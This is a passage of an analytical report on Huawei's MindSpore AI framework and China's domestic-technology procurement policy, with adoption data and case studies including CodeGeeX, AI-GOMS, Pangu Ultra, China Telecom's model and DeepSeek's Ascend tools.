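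The order could affect many data centres, since Reuters found that most in China had received some state money. However, the sources did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces, and they did not identify the regulators behind it. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists the ban as in force with no end date, but that entry dates from the day of the Reuters report and does not independently confirm it.

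Local governments have made domestic chips cheaper to run. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have many data centres, cut the electricity bills of large ones by up to half if they use Chinese chips rather than Nvidia's, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The discount offsets the lower efficiency of Chinese chips. Wccftech cites a *Financial Times* figure that they are 30 to 50 percent less power-efficient than the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. With a half-price tariff, a chip that is 50 percent less efficient costs as much to power as an H20 for the same work, and one that is 30 percent less efficient costs about 71 percent as much.

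Unlike a purchasing list, which only gets data centres to buy chips, the discount rewards them for running the chips. Neither the list nor the discount depends on the framework, so a centre that runs PyTorch on Ascend qualifies just as one that runs MindSpore does.

### No category for frameworks

Judging by the published categories, no xinchuang catalogue or certificate covers AI frameworks. According to Li, Anke certification traditionally covered products such as computers, servers, operating systems and databases. The centres added chips in May 2026. The ministry's earlier lists of "safe and reliable" products consisted of processors, operating systems and databases.

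Provincial practice looks similar. Jiangsu scores model xinchuang projects partly on how much of their technology is domestic. Its scoring guide, *江苏省信创标杆工程评价标准*, counts chips, complete machines, storage, peripherals and network equipment as hardware, and operating systems, databases and middleware as basic software. The guide doesn't mention AI frameworks, though an assessor could conceivably count one as middleware, which sits between the operating system and the applications. The ministry's December list is unpublished and might contain a framework, but Wu reported only that processors were added.

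MindSpore has security certificates from abroad. The sec-certs database lists one for version 1.2 under the Dutch branch of Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating the security of IT products, and another for version 1.9, valid until April 2029. These may reassure foreign customers, but they are not Anke certificates and do not count in xinchuang purchasing.

### A free framework inside a paid product

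Purchasing rules govern spending, and anyone can download MindSpore for nothing. It can still reach a government office inside something the office pays for.

Zhongke Hongyun, a Chinese software company, worked with Huawei on an "all-domestic" AI platform for customers in key industries who urgently wanted to replace foreign technology. The platform, described in MindSpore's *MindSpore携手中科弘云打造全国产AI中台解决方案* (2021), runs on Huawei's A800-9000 servers and is meant for organisations without skilled AI engineers. Their staff use a visual interface to label images, pick a ready-made model and start training it in MindSpore. The models include ResNet, which classifies whole images, and YOLO, which finds objects within them. The platform then installs the trained model in the cloud, on local equipment or on a device.

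A customer for such a package pays for servers, platform software and support. Zhongke Hongyun chooses the framework for the customer, at no extra charge, and it need not appear in the tender. The MindSpore project reported that using MindSpore raised Zhongke Hongyun's development efficiency by about 30 percent when the company adapted the platform to Huawei's servers, but gave no baseline for that figure and named no customers.

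The platform also received MindSpore certification, which Huawei, not the state, gives to partners' products. Compatibility certificates can still be useful in official competitions. In 2024 Shanghai held a selection of outstanding xinchuang solutions to guide buyers in government, finance, energy and other sectors. The city asked applicants bundling several products to supply compatibility certificates, third-party test reports or similar proof for each one (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *关于组织开展2024年上海市优秀信创解决方案征集遴选工作的通知*, 2024). Beijing offered up to 30 million yuan for a successful first solution. It tied the reward to the value of the xinchuang purchase excluding hardware, which gives suppliers a reason to sell more software and services with the servers (Beijing Municipal Government, 2024).

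Sinobest, a Guangzhou company that builds e-government systems, uses MindSpore as the base for a suite of data mining, analysis and prediction tools. According to MindSpore, Sinobest has worked for a thousand administrative institutions in fields such as policing, medical insurance and education. That figure covers the company's whole business, and far fewer institutions may use the MindSpore suite.

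### From buying Ascend to using MindSpore

The state's purchases of Ascend chips do not always benefit MindSpore, because some of the chips go unused. An executive at a state-owned financial institution told Wu that it had set aside 100 million yuan in 2025 for domestic AI chips from the purchasing list, and that most of the chips it had bought were idle. Its trading models ran on Nvidia's hardware, and moving them to Huawei's would require a lot of adaptation, including rewriting code in a language the staff did not know.

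Buyers who use their Ascend chips need CANN, but they can keep PyTorch, which nothing in the reported lists or data-centre rules forbids. A state order for Ascend chips is therefore good evidence that CANN is spreading if the chips are used, but only weak evidence that MindSpore is.

The link is stronger when a supplier has already built MindSpore into its product, as Zhongke Hongyun did. A buyer who insists on domestic software at every layer might also reject PyTorch because of its American origin, though Jiangsu's scoring guide gives no explicit credit for doing so. But state buyers can now choose among certified chips from seven makers, and a supplier that wants its platform to run on several of them has less reason to commit to a framework that Huawei develops around its own chips.

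### A guaranteed market with a shortage of chips

Supporters of mandated demand argue that a weak product can't improve until people use it, and that few will choose it while a better foreign one is available. State orders provide money for development and users who find faults. "The growth of software requires continuous feedback from users," the business adviser Han Lin told Liza Lin. A local official recalled that in 2016 KylinOS, a Chinese operating system, took a whole day to open and close a spreadsheet, and compared the latest version to Windows 7. The policy is meant to produce this kind of progress, but the account is one person's memory, and KylinOS might have improved anyway.

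The state can create a market for domestic processors. In *CPU self-sufficiency*, Xie (2026) reported that they accounted for 61 percent of public-sector desktop purchases in 2025, but only about 20 percent of China's whole processor market. The two figures cover slightly different products, but they suggest that most buyers outside the public sector still choose foreign processors.

Critics object first that the policy makes buyers use weaker products. Lin reported that some state-owned companies have delayed replacing their core business systems because they doubt that the domestic alternatives are stable enough. Protection may also remove the pressure to compete. The Takshashila Institution's *China’s Electronics Domestic Substitution Mandate Is a Sign of Weakness* argues that such import substitution is expensive and makes a country's exports less competitive.

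AI chips are also in short supply. MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* says that Chinese chips are neither as good nor as plentiful as Western ones, and that all the Chinese designers depend on one manufacturer, SMIC. American sanctions limit the equipment SMIC can buy, and its factories ran at more than 93 percent of capacity in 2025. During a shortage, a purchasing mandate does little to increase output in the short term and mostly determines who gets the chips, so AI companies lose access to any Ascend chips that sit idle in state banks. Leading Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they use through partners abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

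Supply does not limit MindSpore, because Huawei can copy software at almost no cost. MindSpore would benefit from having many users who were required to adopt it, but the state has so far required the use of domestic chips, operating systems and databases, not domestic frameworks.

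## Who uses MindSpore, and how others run on Huawei chips

No rule requires the use of MindSpore, so its spread depends mostly on what developers prefer. Most prefer PyTorch, including many who work on Ascend. The public data are counts of stars, search results, downloads and papers, none of which measures how much computing people do with MindSpore. Accounts by teams that have trained models with it fill some of the gap.

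### Stars, search results and downloads

On GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, users can star projects they like. According to CAICT's white paper, MindSpore had 2,700 stars there in January 2022, compared with 17,500 for Baidu's PaddlePaddle, 53,700 for PyTorch and 163,000 for TensorFlow. On Gitee, where Huawei had first published the code, MindSpore led the Chinese frameworks with 6,100 stars to PaddlePaddle's 3,600.

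CAICT concluded that MindSpore was the "most used framework in the Chinese community". But its Gitee table covered only Chinese frameworks, and the stars it counted measure attention more than use. In the same tables, MindSpore had 37,308 commits (saved changes to the framework's own code) on GitHub, not far behind PyTorch's 43,390, but only 267 contributors, compared with PyTorch's 2,137. This suggests that a fairly small group was working hard on MindSpore, but it is weak evidence of how many people trained models with it.

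In 2025 MERICS searched Gitee and got 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. This is better evidence because it includes the foreign frameworks and comes from MindSpore's home site. It is still rough, since a student's exercise and a model with 200 billion parameters each count as one result, and PyTorch had a head start of several years. But a gap of about fifteen to one is too wide for these flaws to explain. MERICS judged that adoption seemed limited beyond Huawei's own models and some early industrial uses.

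In December 2025, Cui reported more than 13 million downloads, the newest and most flattering count. This total doesn't measure the number of users, because it is cumulative and a company's automated systems may download the same package thousands of times.

### Sponsored papers

MindSpore has done best in counts of research papers. According to CAICT, which used data from the site Papers With Code, 10 percent of the papers based on any AI framework in October 2021 used MindSpore, the second-highest share that month. Over all of 2021, PyTorch had 58.56 percent and TensorFlow was second with 12.38 percent.

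Huawei had been paying for some of this research. In 2020 it set up an academic fund for MindSpore with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. The fund put 16 million yuan into more than 120 projects, or roughly 130,000 yuan each, and CAICT cited the October figure as a sign of its success. The grants gave researchers a reason to use MindSpore regardless of its quality, so the papers are weak evidence of what they would otherwise choose. It would be better evidence if the same people kept using MindSpore after the money ran out, but a single month's figure cannot show whether they did.

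Teaching may have a more lasting effect. By early 2022 more than 100 universities offered MindSpore courses, with support from a programme that Huawei ran with the Ministry of Education. The ministry was therefore directly helping to train future MindSpore users, although many of those students probably learned PyTorch as well.

### Two months of training CodeGeeX

Tsinghua University, the Beijing AI company Zhipu and Huawei developed CodeGeeX, a model that writes computer code. They trained its 13 billion parameters with MindSpore over two months in 2022 (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *CodeGeeX*). They divided each copy of the model among 8 Ascend 910 chips and ran 192 copies on different data, using 1,536 chips in all. They met "numerous unknown technical and engineering challenges", which they attributed to Ascend and MindSpore being newer than Nvidia's chips and the American frameworks.

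The team improved MindSpore along the way by fusing small operations and using a tuning tool to pick faster operators. Throughput rose from 24.2 billion to 54.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That is 2.24 times the old speed, an increase of 124 percent, though Zheng and colleagues call it an improvement of 224 percent.

Even so, training took two months. The model processed 850 billion tokens, which would take about 16 days at the higher speed and 35 at the lower. The cluster must therefore have stood idle or run below its original speed for part of that time.

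To offer CodeGeeX to the public, the team wrote a second version in PyTorch for Nvidia chips, though the model could still run on Ascend. They compressed the PyTorch version from 26.9 to 14.7 gigabytes so that it would fit on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

### Moving an ocean model from PyTorch

Researchers from Tsinghua and Huawei moved AI-GOMS, an ocean model originally written in PyTorch, to MindSpore (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Deploying Atmospheric and Oceanic AI Models on Chinese Hardware and Framework*). AI-GOMS forecasts ocean currents, temperature and salinity up to 30 days ahead. The team also tested two weather models, FourCastNet and GraphCast, on Chinese chips, but reported MindSpore results only for AI-GOMS.

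First, the team rebuilt the model as a static graph with fixed input sizes, since a PyTorch script can change the model while it runs. Next, it looked for a MindSpore counterpart to every PyTorch operator. Some were missing or incompatible, and the Fourier functions central to AI-GOMS were among the difficult ones. The team wrote new operators or rebuilt the calculations from simpler parts. Finally, it turned on features such as 16-bit arithmetic and whole-graph compilation.

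The table gives the main training results, all measured on 16 chips with the same batch size. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Chip | Framework | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | PyTorch | 5,400 | 75 | 112.5 |
| Nvidia A100 | MindSpore | 5,500 | 75 | 114.6 |
| Ascend 910B | PyTorch | 5,580 | 75 | 116.3 |
| Ascend 910B | MindSpore | 5,400 | 70 | 105.0 |

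On Ascend, MindSpore reduced training time by about 10 percent, or 11 hours. Each epoch was 3 percent faster, but most of the saving came from needing five fewer epochs. The team stopped training when the error levelled off and reported one result for each setting, so the saving may be partly due to chance. A second test with a smaller batch also needed five fewer epochs, which makes chance alone a somewhat less likely explanation.

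In tests by Sun, Luo and colleagues, the finished model produced forecasts 11 percent faster in MindSpore than in PyTorch on both the Ascend chip and Nvidia's A100. They took the Ascend result as a sign that MindSpore is particularly good at optimising for Ascend, but the equal gain on the A100 weakens that interpretation. Accuracy stayed within 5 percent of the original, though temperature forecasts were slightly worse.

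Saving eleven hours on a five-day training run is hardly worth rewriting the model. For a company that trains for months on thousands of chips, a 10 percent saving could pay for a team of engineers. MindSpore therefore suits a few large users who have Huawei's help better than the many small users who would show up in a search of Gitee.

### Pangu Ultra and the PyTorch route

Huawei lets developers who don't use MindSpore keep using PyTorch on its chips. MERICS attributes the company's continued work on PyTorch, and its entry into the PyTorch Foundation in 2023, to MindSpore's slow adoption. That is plausible, though a chipmaker would want to support the most popular framework anyway.

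The PyTorch adapter lets PyTorch scripts run on Ascend, but a large language model also needs software to divide it among thousands of chips. Nvidia's Megatron-LM does this for PyTorch, and Huawei's MindSpeed library adapts Megatron-LM to Ascend. Despite the similar name, MindSpeed is a separate product from MindSpore.

Huawei very probably took this route itself, using PyTorch to train Pangu Ultra, one of its leading models. *Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025) reports that Huawei trained the 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. A footnote lists the training framework as MindSpeed and Megatron. It doesn't mention PyTorch, but Megatron is a PyTorch library. Four years earlier, Huawei had trained PanGu-α in MindSpore.

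The team ran 128 copies of the model, each divided into 8 pipeline stages, with 8 chips sharing the work of each stage. Chips in a pipeline sit idle while it fills and empties. With p stages and n small batches of data, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + n). Each copy processed 16 batches, so the idle share was 7/23, or about 30 percent. The team then gave every chip six small slices of the model instead of one large one, which let later stages start sooner and cut the idle share to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8 percent. After further tuning, training used more than 52 percent of the chips' theoretical peak. By 2025, then, Ascend users no longer needed MindSpore to train a very large model efficiently.

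Developers can also run a finished model on Ascend chips without MindSpore. Huawei has contributed a plug-in that lets vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, work with Ascend and other chips. *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026) describes instructions, published by the Ascend community, that AI agents can follow to convert a PyTorch model into Ascend's own file format through the exchange format ONNX.

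### China Telecom's model

The best recent evidence for MindSpore comes from China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. In early December 2026 it released Xing4.1-Preview, a language model with 285 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) cites media reports that the company trained the model entirely with MindSpore on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's design to suit the chips, which are strong in overall computing power but weaker at vector operations. The design changes, together with changes to the training system, raised throughput by 15 to 30 percent.

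Zhipu also used MindSpore to train GLM-Image, an image-generating model it released in January 2026. MindSpore is evidently still capable of serious work, and MERICS's small search count would not reflect the importance of a run on 8,000 chips.

China Telecom is not a typical customer, however. Telecoms is a priority industry in xinchuang, and a state-owned company has political reasons to use domestic technology at every layer. It also had access to Huawei's engineers. Chi and Xu mention models that ByteDance and Meituan, two large private internet companies, trained on domestic chips, but do not say which framework either used.

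### DeepSeek's work below and beside the framework

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose models anyone can download, is a more revealing case because it has no obligation to promote Huawei's software. According to MERICS, in 2025 DeepSeek considered the Ascend 910C inadequate for training. Three events in 2026 linked its models to Ascend, although DeepSeek was not responsible for the first.

In June, Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen announced that they had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a very large body of text. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) does not list DeepSeek among the partners, and the Shenzhen government presented the project as third-party work (新浪财经, *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型*,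 2026).

快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) reported that the team completed more than 1,500 training steps and used 34.9 percent of the chips' peak performance. At the final speed of 27 seconds per step, 1,500 steps take about 11 hours. The run is a useful demonstration, but far smaller than training such a model from scratch. None of these reports names the framework, so the project isn't evidence for either MindSpore or PyTorch.

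On 30 September DeepSeek released tools for Ascend. The main one is a version of TileLang, a language for writing operators. Programmers normally write Ascend operators in Ascend C, which requires them to manage many details of the chip. TileLang lets them describe the calculation more simply and translates it into Ascend C. DeepSeek also released libraries for matrix multiplication, communication between chips and other common tasks, each matching one it had already published for Nvidia. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, quotes DeepSeek as saying that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart. This would make it easier for DeepSeek to train on Ascend, but does not mean it has done so.

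These tools work below the framework, at the level of CANN. DeepSeek's announcement described building an "independent and controllable" software ecosystem, the phrase Xi Jinping had used in 2025. DeepSeek said the first priority was a general language for programming chips, according to 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. DeepSeek thus adopted the state's goal but put the language for writing operators ahead of a domestic framework.

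DeepSeek's second release, on 1 December, was DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve its V4.1-Flash model to customers. It schedules requests, manages memory and runs the model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips or the Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample from Ascend machines, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then produced about 138 tokens a second. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) points out that caching helped with most of the input, so a service with less repeated input would be slower. DeepInfer is an alternative to MindSpore rather than a layer beneath it, because it runs finished models, which is one of the jobs Huawei designed MindSpore to do.

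MindSpore does not appear in the reported details of either release. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) describes DeepInfer's components from DeepSeek's GitHub page and mentions only the two families of chips and the code that drives them. DeepSeek seems to have bypassed MindSpore while making Ascend much more useful.

Huawei still gains from this. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that each company supplies what the other lacks: Huawei has chips and the software closest to them, and DeepSeek has demanding models and the engineers to make the chips work well. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028, and call the surrounding software mature. A year earlier, MERICS had reported that crashes were frequent and that developers were reluctant to move their models to CANN. If Shan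 and Patel are right, the software beneath MindSpore has improved quickly, partly through the work of DeepSeek, which doesn't appear to use MindSpore.

### Does China need its own framework?

MERICS considers it unlikely that Washington could cut China off from PyTorch, because the framework has a permissive licence. If its American developers stopped cooperating, Chinese companies could continue from the latest version.

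One argument for a domestic framework is that PyTorch's licence covers code that is already public but gives Chinese companies no say in what the maintainers do next. GitHub is an American site that could become inaccessible, and MERICS notes that China's industry ministry backed Gitee in 2020 partly to ensure continued access to code. MERICS also counts China's future place in the global open-source community among the country's vulnerabilities. Huawei can also change its own framework as soon as a new Ascend chip requires it, whereas an adapter for PyTorch has to follow decisions made first for other hardware.

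These are good reasons for Huawei to maintain MindSpore, but weaker reasons for others to adopt it. If China lost access to new versions of PyTorch, a Chinese offshoot of the existing code would run nearly all of today's scripts unchanged. Moving to MindSpore would mean repeating the conversion work done on AI-GOMS thousands of times. AI agents may make such conversions much easier, but they would also make a Chinese PyTorch easier to maintain.

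MindSpore can be valuable as insurance even if it isn't popular, as long as Huawei keeps it up to date and enough engineers know how to use it. Projects such as China Telecom's help with both. But this insurance mainly protects Ascend's customers. When Sun, Luo and colleagues tested a chip from Sugon, another Chinese maker, they had to use PyTorch because MindSpore did not support the chip.

China wants independence from American software, but it has certified AI chips from seven Chinese companies and may not want a framework so closely tied to one of them, Huawei. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence offers an alternative, FlagOS, an open-source software layer that already connects 35 chips from 21 makers, according to Chi and Xu.
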